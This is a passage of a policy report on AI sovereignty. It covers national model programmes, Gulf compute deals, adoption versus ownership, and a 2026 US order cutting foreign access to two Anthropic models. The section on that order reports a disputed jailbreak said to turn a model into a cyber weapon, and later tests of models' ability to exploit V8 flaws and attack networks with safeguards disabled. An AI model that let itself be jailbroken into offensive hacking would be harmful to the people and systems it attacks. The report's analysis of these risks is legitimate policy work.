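Other governments have started by building an AI model, which takes less time than building a chip industry. Even if the model never reaches the frontier, it can support the national language, and local researchers can learn from building it.

| Country | Public support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About 530 billion won ($380 million) for a competition | Three of five teams passed the first review in January 2026; a fourth joined in February |
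| Japan | A plan for about 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) over five years, reported in December 2025 | A new company would train a trillion-parameter model |
| India | 103.7 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years for the whole IndiaAI Mission | Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026 |
| Switzerland | Universities' staff and time on a public supercomputer | Apertus, released in September 2025 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters |

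South Korea runs its programme as a knockout competition. The science ministry chose five teams in August 2025, gave them chips and data, and planned to eliminate teams in regular reviews until two remained. It wants models that reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's best. In the first review, it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, because Naver's entry used a component with trained weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Many engineers would call that sensible reuse of open work, but the ministry defines a Korean model more strictly. Its rule gives Korean teams practice in every stage of training, but also makes them use scarce compute to recreate components that others have already released for free.

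South Korea has more bargaining power than most middle powers because SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. About 50,000 are for government projects, and the rest are for companies such as Samsung, Hyundai and Naver. The total is nearly half the minimum number of chips for all seven European gigafactories combined.

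Japan has gone further by investing in chip manufacturing. It has subsidised computing time for model developers since 2024, and has also committed more than a trillion yen to Rapidus, a company that aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido from 2027. Rapidus has made prototype transistors, but it has to learn in a few years what TSMC learned over decades, and it still needs customers willing to move their designs to it. If Rapidus succeeds, Japan will have a domestic source of advanced chips, which none of the other countries' programmes offers.

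India rents chips from private cloud companies and offers them to startups and researchers for less than a dollar an hour. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* counts 34,381 chips from 14 providers. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam to build a national language model and allocated it 4,096 H100s for six months. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, those chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time, a quarter of the threshold the American Diffusion Framework used to identify the most powerful closed models. That is enough to train a serious model that handles Indian languages well, though frontier developers have far more computing power. Sarvam drew criticism in India for an earlier model adapted from one of Mistral's open models, but it trained its 2026 models from scratch.

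Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre trained the model Apertus on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. They published the training data and methods as well as the weights, so outsiders can check what went into the model and, with enough compute, rebuild it. Outsiders cannot do this with most Chinese open-weight models. A court or hospital that must explain its decisions may value this transparency more than a higher benchmark score. However, Apertus is well behind commercial models on difficult tasks, so a public body that wanted the best coding assistant would need a different model.

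### Hosting American compute in the Gulf

The Gulf states have used their money and energy to attract American companies. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company closely linked to the ruling family, is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. The complete campus could hold 2.5 million Nvidia chips, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, about four times the minimum number for all of Europe's gigafactories combined. The developers planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026, so most of the 5 gigawatts is still only planned.

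The Emirates had to give up some of their ties with China first. Under American pressure, G42 began removing Huawei equipment and selling its Chinese investments in 2023. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that December, "We cannot work with both sides." Four months later, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that the American and Emirati governments backed. The agreement set security rules for the technology. In the 2025 deal, the Emirates also promised to bring their security regulations closer to American ones and to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home.

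Saudi Arabia made a similar choice. The head of Alat, a state-owned electronics company, said in May 2024 that the company would withdraw its investments from China if the United States asked. A year later the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain, which is meant to provide data centres, cloud services and Arabic models. Humain ordered 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for its first phase and aims for about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030.

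The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia waited months for export licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. G42's allotment was 1.4 percent of what the finished Emirati campus could hold. Washington can therefore enforce its conditions each time the Gulf states need more chips. The remote-access rule of November 2026 restored a general licence requirement for the region.

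Gulf officials can still call this national capacity because the buildings and power plants are in their territory, and their companies will own some of the chips and learn to run very large sites. American developers that come to rely on a campus in Abu Dhabi will also have a reason to argue for good relations with the emirate. Europe insists more on legal control than the Gulf does but is adding less compute.

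Data centres in the Gulf are exposed to war and water scarcity. In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* estimates that a cluster of only 1,024 chips with evaporative cooling would use 34.3 million litres of water a year in the Emirates. Immersing the hardware in a cooling liquid would save 98 percent of that water but cost more to build.

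### What Kenya could afford

Kenya published a national AI strategy in March 2025 that calls for local data, infrastructure and models. The country has the same reasons as France or Britain to worry about foreign suppliers, and a stronger reason to worry about language, because commercial developers earn little from Swahili speakers. But its peak electricity demand is less than half what the Abu Dhabi campus would need.

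A small public cluster is still feasible. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* models a 1,024-chip system that would draw up to 2.35 megawatts, about a thousandth of Kenya's peak demand. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $31 million. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, they could train a model the size of the larger Apertus in roughly six months. Kenya gets most of its electricity from geothermal, hydroelectric and wind power, so a cluster there would emit about a seventh as much carbon dioxide as the same cluster in India or Bangladesh.

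The grid quickly limits larger projects. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya, starting at 100 megawatts and possibly growing to a gigawatt. At full size, the foreign-controlled data centre would use more than two fifths of the country's peak electricity supply. In sub-Saharan Africa, where 600 million people have no electricity, a government would struggle to justify committing that much power to a data centre unless the project paid for new power plants that also served households.

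African governments have discussed sharing the expense. Forty-nine countries endorsed a declaration in Kigali in 2025 that proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, but lenders and investors have yet to commit most of the money. In the meantime, the cheapest way to gain some control is to adapt an existing open-weight model. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit, adapted Meta's Llama to help answer pregnant women's questions in Swahili. It did not need a frontier model or a national data centre, and Meta cannot take back the nonprofit's copy.

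## The case for adoption and managed dependence over ownership

Jacaranda Health uses a model built outside Kenya to help Kenyan mothers. Critics of national AI programmes think most governments should encourage many more projects like this and pay for fewer national models and data centres. They argue that earlier technologies most benefited the countries that used them widely, which were often not the countries that invented them. They also argue that no government can own every layer of the AI stack, so governments should choose carefully which foreign suppliers to rely on and bargain for good terms.

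### What earlier industrial revolutions rewarded

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical argument for adoption in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which keep improving, have uses throughout the economy and become more valuable as people invent things to go with them. Ding thinks these technologies shift the balance of power through many industries at once, and more slowly than in a common account, in which a country rises by dominating a new industry while it is growing fast.

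Ding compares the two explanations in three periods. His account of Britain's rise in the early nineteenth century stresses the spread of machinery and mechanical skill through the whole economy, rather than the cotton industry, which often gets the credit. France had outstanding scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could install, repair and adapt machines. Before the First World War, the United States overtook Britain. Germany led the new chemical industry, but American manufacturers used machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely. In the 1980s, Japan won much of the market for consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. It did not, which Ding attributes to American companies using computers in more industries.

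Ding attributes these differences mainly to education and technical associations, which gave many people the engineering skills the new technology required. American colleges taught practical engineering, and engineers' associations agreed on standard screws and parts, so a mechanic in one town could repair a machine from another. He told Kaiser Kuo's *Sinica* podcast (2025) that leadership depends less on having the most brilliant Silicon Valley than on how well technology spreads from there to places like Iowa City.

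Adopting a new technology can take a long time. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and that they took about two more decades to reach half. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around the motors before they gained much from them.

Ding's theory is based on only three periods, and the countries in them could usually get hold of the technology. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, but its rivals obtained both. An American mill owner who had hired a British mechanic kept what the mechanic knew, whereas a country that rents a frontier model can lose it overnight. AI might also need fewer skilled people than earlier technologies if it can help install itself. For example, an AI agent that rewrites a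 company's old software replaces some of the engineers who are essential in Ding's theory.

### China's gap between invention and use

Ding thinks that observers overrate China because they count its inventions. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), he sorts the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking of countries, into those that measure new advances and those that measure adoption. China's average rank was about 14th for new advances and 47th for adoption. Counting inventions would also have misled observers about two earlier powers. The United States of the late nineteenth century trailed Europe in science but adopted new methods quickly. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, but its factories were slow to use new technology and its growth eventually faltered.

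In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding gives three reasons to expect the same problem with AI: Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt earlier information technology, regulation stood in the way, and skilled workers were scarce. To measure the supply of skills, he counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. This tests his theory better than counting star researchers would, because a country needs many competent teachers to train engineers for ordinary companies.

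If Ding is right, China's more recent innovation figures, though impressive, are weak evidence of how many of its factories and hospitals use AI well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* reports that China received nearly 70 percent of the world's AI patents in 2024–25, and that Chinese organisations employ 37 percent of top AI researchers, compared with 32 percent for American ones.

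However, Ding's evidence on adoption is several years old, and the Chinese government has since made adoption the centre of its AI Plus initiative. Companies can also try free open-weight models without buying a licence, which removes one obstacle to adoption. China could still miss its targets, but Ding's theory gives it good reason to set them.

### Which countries use AI most

Microsoft publishes the broadest comparison of national AI adoption, covering 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. The table's first-quarter figures for the world, the Emirates and the United States come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The other figures come from two news reports on the next edition, InfoQuest's *Microsoft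 Says Global Gen AI Use Keeps Rising* (2026) and IT Home's *Microsoft Report: Global AI Adoption Reaches 18.8%* (2026).

| Economy | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Frontier developer at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% | No |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% | No |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% | Yes |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% | No |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% | |
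| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% | No |

The United States has most of the world's frontier models and AI compute but ranks only 21st in adoption. Singapore is second with 64.3 percent, and Ireland, France and Norway are close to 50 percent. None of these countries has a frontier developer, though France has Mistral. Countries can therefore use AI widely without owning frontier models. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* attributes high adoption to early investment in digital infrastructure, AI skills and government use of AI, which is broadly what Ding would predict.

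Income also affects adoption. The rate averages 28.8 percent in the richer countries that Microsoft groups as the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South, and the gap is growing. A government that cannot afford a frontier model may also struggle to pay for the electricity, internet connections and training that adoption requires.

These figures measure how many people have used AI, not how much a country gains from it. Someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as an engineer who runs AI agents all day. Microsoft bases its estimates on usage data from its own products, adjusted for differences between countries, so they are probably least reliable where people mostly use other companies' software, as in China.

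Surveys suggest that much business use of AI is shallow. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, in which 27 percent did not use AI, 33 percent used it infrequently, 31 percent moderately and only 7 percent significantly. The firms most often named a lack of AI skills as the main barrier, which supports Ding's emphasis on training.

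Economists also disagree about how much widespread use of AI is worth. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Anthropic estimated in late 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity, or almost 20 percent over a decade. Anthropic sells AI, and Acemoglu made his estimate before the recent advances, so the truth could easily lie between them. If Acemoglu is closer, countries have little reason to hurry to adopt AI or to build it.

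### Choosing what to depend on

*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), written with the Austrian defence ministry, concludes that only the United States and China could realistically secure independent access to every layer of the AI stack. Späth thinks most states waste effort competing at the AI frontier, where they cannot win. He calls the alternative "managed dependency", in which a government chooses whom to rely on, finds second suppliers where it can and negotiates the terms.

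A health ministry might manage its dependence by renting an American model for most of its work, keeping an open-weight model ready on its own servers, and buying only software that works with either. It would pay a little more each year than if it only rented, and lose some quality if it were cut off from the American model. Training a national model would cost far more and might produce something worse than the open-weight model the ministry could have downloaded.

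Several institutions published versions of this advice in September 2026. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) counts more than 60 countries with national AI strategies and criticises these strategies for usually starting from what a government wants to own. The Forum recommends that governments decide layer by layer what to build, adapt or get from partners, and in what order. A country with plenty of energy and money but few engineers would choose differently from one with good universities and no data centres. The Forum also notes that only countries that are already strong can gain influence by exporting AI.

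In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Belli (2026) agrees that most countries cannot be self-sufficient but asks more of them. He defines AI sovereignty as the capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. His framework has eight layers, and strategies focused on chips tend to neglect some of them, such as connectivity, education and research, cybersecurity and AI safety. One of his three principles is interoperability, which means that systems from different suppliers work together, so a customer can replace one without replacing everything.

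Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also rejects both matching the superpowers and cutting oneself off from them, but puts more weight on collective action. It argues that no middle power can equal American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can keep a real choice between the two. The Tony Blair Institute is less concerned about relying on foreign suppliers. It treats sovereignty as the freedom to make strategic choices and wants governments to make getting and using the best AI a high priority. One of the institute's biggest donors is the foundation of Larry Ellison, who co-founded the American cloud company Oracle, so the institute has a potential conflict of interest when it advises governments to rely on such companies.

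These proposals differ most on how much a country must be able to do for itself. The World Economic Forum wants governments to treat trusted partnerships as part of sovereignty rather than as a fallback. That works only while the partner stays trustworthy, and the American order against foreign use of Anthropic's best models applied to allies too. Belli's version is safer because a country with its own researchers can run and repair an open-weight model if a partner withdraws, but it is slower because training researchers takes years.

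Analysts also disagree about how good the fallback has to be. Späth thinks open models give other countries enough capability for most purposes, because they repeatedly catch up with the frontier within months, a pattern he calls a "rubber-band dynamic". But Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *Import Imperatives* that competition may become so close that firms and workers with slightly worse AI lose to those with the best. A few months' delay could ruin a software company or leave a bank's security team with weaker tools than its attackers have, though it would hardly matter to a tax office, which has no competitors.

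Leicht still prefers adoption to building a national frontier model. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) describe adapting frontier AI to government and the economy as the race that middle powers can still win. They want durable guarantees of access to imported models, and they warn against "waiting for a sovereign solution that never arrives". Ball also helped draft the AI Action Plan for the government that most wants these countries to import AI.

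Leicht and Ball acknowledge that AI may move income from workers to the owners of capital, and from the countries that use it to those that build it. Enthusiasts for adoption often overlook this cost of importing AI. Suppose a French insurer replaces staff who cost €10 million a year with an American service that costs €4 million. Its profit rises by €6 million, and at a 25 percent tax rate the state collects €1.5 million more. But if the state had been collecting 40 percent of the wage bill in taxes and contributions, it loses €4 million and must also pay any unemployment benefits. The country may be richer overall once the workers find other jobs, but until then its government has less money to help them.

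### Holding a position that others need

A country has more bargaining power if its suppliers also need something from it. Chatham House says middle powers can specialise in part of the stack, align with a superpower, share resources with similar countries or hedge between the two superpowers. It presents the United Arab Emirates as an example of alignment from a position of strength. A poorer state that aligned with a superpower would have much less say over the terms.

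The Netherlands and South Korea have the best specialist positions, through ASML's lithography machines and Korean high-bandwidth memory. Other governments cannot easily copy these positions, because both took decades of work by companies that did not know how important AI would become. However, they protect the two countries only partly. The MATCH Act could let the United States restrict ASML's sales to China without Dutch consent. South Korea can threaten to delay memory shipments, but SK Hynix and Samsung would lose their best customers if it followed through.

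Some positions in AI depend more on trust than on technology. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), which compares South Korea, Singapore and India, starts from the fact that the United States and China cannot reliably verify each other's claims about their AI systems. A capable third country could test and certify systems and help companies meet both sides' rules. This would cost much less than building a chip factory. But no country has tried it on a large scale, and both superpowers would have to let the third country examine systems they regard as secret.

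In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Leicht suggested that governments ask what will stay scarce if intelligence becomes abundant. Industrial capacity is one candidate. He called this an imperfect fix, because the United States would still have more leverage and would have a reason to rebuild its own industry and buy less from abroad. He presents the aim mainly as avoiding a gradual, irreversible decline.

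### Pooling with other countries

At Davos in January 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney urged middle powers to act together. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose between great powers and giant cloud companies. But countries outside the United States and China host less than a fifth of the world's AI compute, and American companies own some of that. A coalition could pool only part of the rest, because most of it already serves paying customers.

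Pooling money to train a frontier model would keep these countries at the frontier only a little longer. If the cost of leading-edge models doubled every year, the low end of Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate, four countries that combined equal budgets could keep up for two years longer than one country alone. If the cost grew 3.5-fold each year, the high end of the estimate, they would gain about thirteen months. After that they would need more members or much bigger budgets.

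In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) proposes that small groups of countries that trust each other combine different strengths instead of seeking full independence. One country might contribute chip-making equipment, another cheap electricity and a third researchers who test models for safety. The group wouldn't need to match the frontier to be useful. Its members could negotiate contracts with American developers together, promise each other computing time in an emergency or share the cost of maintaining an open-weight model.

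Joint purchasing looks like the most promising of these, because it requires no new technology and larger customers get better terms. But governments want jobs and data centres on their own soil. Even the EU, whose common institutions are stronger than any new coalition's would be, plans to spread its gigafactories over several sites. Members also differ in how much they fear Washington. A country that depends on American troops may prefer its own deal, and the United States can encourage that by offering one.

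### If AI speeds up AI research

Advocates of adoption assume that countries have time to adopt. If AI takes over AI research, the leaders' advantage may compound, as advocates of chip controls expect, and become decisive while other countries are still retraining their civil servants to use AI.

The developers' own measurements from 2026 give this objection some weight. In September, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring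 training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models.

Research speed does not rise in proportion to these shares. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic would finish its research about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent, it would finish ten times as fast, so automating the last human tasks adds the most speed. Experiments would still have to wait for chips. Even so, a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is very fast, and nobody can safely assume it will stop at a convenient level.

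The tasks that remain may be the hardest to automate. In November, Epoch AI tested six recent models on work from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the most important findings. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to be transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously, but argue that people and organisations will determine the pace of AI's effects. However good the model is, a hospital still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The European Central Bank's survey fits this view, since few firms were making significant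 use of AI three years after ChatGPT appeared.

Their reply is more convincing for the economy than for security. Ding and Allan Dafoe argued in "Engines of Power" (2023) that electricity changed warfare broadly but slowly, and that it most benefited militaries backed by a strong electrical industry. AI may not follow that pattern in cyberattacks, because a small agency with a much better model could use it without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

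However, the objection doesn't necessarily favour ownership. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while Europe may not have a working gigafactory until the second half of that year. If OpenAI's timetable is right, a government has even less chance of building a competitive frontier developer than it would if progress were slow. A government that expects such rapid progress would do better to secure access to the leaders' models and prepare its institutions to use them quickly.

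Faster progress at the frontier also helps countries that rent access to AI models, as long as developers keep selling their best ones, which they may not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, while its researchers continue to work with AI internally. Foreign customers can still use the older models, but good contracts and well-trained staff will not get them access to models the company has not released.

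## Whether access to foreign models can be cut off

A government can also stop foreigners from using a model that is already on the market. The United States did this on 12 June 2026 with Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Many Europeans concluded that relying on American AI was dangerous. Others saw the restrictions as a mistake that Washington corrected quickly because they were bad for business.

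### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only three days before the order. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the two models as technically similar. The public could use Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse in hacking, biology and chemistry, while only trusted partners could use Mythos 5.

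At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

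Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak that could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method essentially amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an earlier blacklisting, so some observers suspected a political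 motive.

*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) first reported that a second letter, on 26 June, let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees could use it too, but Fable stayed offline. The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and cooperate with the government. According to RANE (2026), the restored service was slightly weaker because Fable now passed some routine coding and debugging tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8.

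Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same moment as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic rather than on the platforms. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks and that government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the order also hurt people using the models to defend computer systems.

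But Fable had been available to most users for only three days, and they could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products. The episode showed that the United States can cut off a model worldwide within hours. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen to a country that lost every American model after relying on them for years.

### An export control on a running service

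The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it notify a single company in confidence that a particular export requires a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comments that a new rule normally involves. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter nevertheless required a licence for foreigners of every nationality, including Canadians.

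The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Fable's users send questions over the internet and receive answers, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. This looks like the kind of remote use the department had long said was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export controls. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

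The government could argue that using a model can amount to obtaining its technology through distillation, in which a developer asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument would succeed, because of how export law treats ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, the version people write and read, can count as an export, but giving them the version a computer runs does not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

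Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. A week later the government withdrew the order, which removed the immediate reason for the suit. The remote-access rule of November 2026 avoided the same legal question by controlling the supply of chips instead of their rental. Companies now have detailed rules for chips but still have little guidance on when the government might restrict a model.

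### What Washington can do next time

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

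Officials finished the framework by their August deadline, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, but Fortune (2026) reports that they have not published the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. A foreign government cannot easily find out whether its companies are on that list or how they could join it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) covers the government's own use of AI and gives the government no new power over public releases. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that Americans depend on for their missions, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. Allied governments would like the same assurance about the American models they use.

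Developers have strong reasons to take part in the voluntary review. The government can send an is-informed letter if it dislikes a release, and the memorandum lets agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the system "voluntary in form", and Tech Policy Press calls it a "de-facto licensing regime".

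Rozenshtein wants Congress to replace improvised letters with clear standards and a defined process. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would give foreign customers more warning but also make cut-offs easier to defend in court.

### How much allies should worry

G7 leaders met at Evian in France a few days after the order. President Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, although he was glad that American officials recognised that frontier models could be dangerous. Newsday (2026) reports that he urged the United States to share its best AI and promised more money for French developers in case cooperation failed. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said, "We are a trusted partner." *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the EU had been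 preparing to join Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, when the order arrived.

Macron also discussed with other leaders how they might get advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto mentions reports of an American-led programme of this kind. Such a programme would give allies better access, but Washington would presumably still decide who qualified.

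The French AI and Digital Council, France's official advisory body on digital policy, drew a more drastic conclusion in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), which argues that Europe must develop its own frontier models and warns that hosting American services in France would not prevent a cut-off. The paper also mentions Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who has been under American sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services. His case involves only one person, but it has already lasted far longer than the loss of Fable.

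There is less evidence that the episode changed what governments buy. The Commission proposed its cloud services law nine days before the order. In October, Britain still planned to rely on American models, including Anthropic's, for its new biosecurity laboratory.

The order lasted less than three weeks and affected two models from one company, which supports the view that it was a brief error. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that all software has flaws that need fixing and that the order hurt American cyber defence. Rozenshtein expected from the start that the government would want to settle quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue from foreign customers, and the government's export policy depends on those customers' trust.

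Commercial interest probably helped end the ban, but the government gave a different reason. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the decision followed a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. American institutions also got Mythos back before foreign ones. If the government had cared mainly about export revenue, it might have started with allies.

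The order hurt the United States partly because it was crude. Anthropic had to switch the models off for American customers too, who had every reason to complain. If developers could reliably check users' nationality, Washington could cut off a single country and lose only that country's business. Commercial pressure would give a small state little protection in a dispute with the United States. It would protect the EU as a whole better, though even a large customer could suffer if it lost its security tools for three weeks during a major cyberattack.

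The history of satellite navigation suggests that allies may build an alternative even if nobody cuts them off. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its long alliance with Washington, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. They think American promises about AI are even harder to trust than those about GPS, because private companies with obligations to shareholders and creditors control the models.

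Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is better evidence of why Europe wants its own frontier models than of whether it will succeed in building them. EU governments agreed to fund Galileo's development in 2002, and it began offering services in 2016. It was still useful after fourteen years because the job of a navigation satellite had hardly changed, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months. Phones can also use GPS and Galileo together, so Europeans gained a backup without giving up GPS.

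### Falling back on open weights

A state can protect itself from a cut-off by running a downloaded open-weight model on its own chips. How much capability it would lose depends on the task. The best recent evidence comes from tests of Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026.

Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of tests of K3's hacking abilities that month by the British and American government institutes that test AI. One test required models to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's browser. The most serious outcome was arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Another test simulated a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through.

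| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

Defenders need similar skills to find weaknesses before attackers do, so this would be a serious loss for a national cyber agency. An ordinary customer would lose less than the comparison suggests, because the testers turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models sold to customers refuse many such requests.

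Other work would suffer much less. Woodward and Rogoyski think models below the frontier can do much routine cyber defence, including sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first. A tax office could probably use K3 to summarise letters and answer staff questions without much loss, though it would have to test this before an emergency.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of K3 would need at least 35 chips, which means five standard eight-chip servers. At $30,000 per chip, the 40 chips in those servers would cost $1.2 million. A cluster of 1,024 chips, like the one researchers modelled for Kenya, could hold 25 copies, and each copy could serve many people at once. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a full system for a government and its critical infrastructure would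 cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Such a system could keep ministries, hospitals and power companies working, but it could not replace the American services that a whole economy uses. Most of the compute outside the United States and China already has customers, so in a general cut-off a government would have to decide who could use that compute.

The length of the cut-off also matters. A downloaded model works as well after three weeks as on the first day, but over several years it would fall behind unless its owner could improve or replace it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research that better methods alone halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. After two years, attackers could therefore train a model as good as the state's frozen one with about an eighth of the compute. The state would also eventually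 need new chips, and the American department that issued the order against Fable also decides on export licences for chips.

### If open models become harder to get

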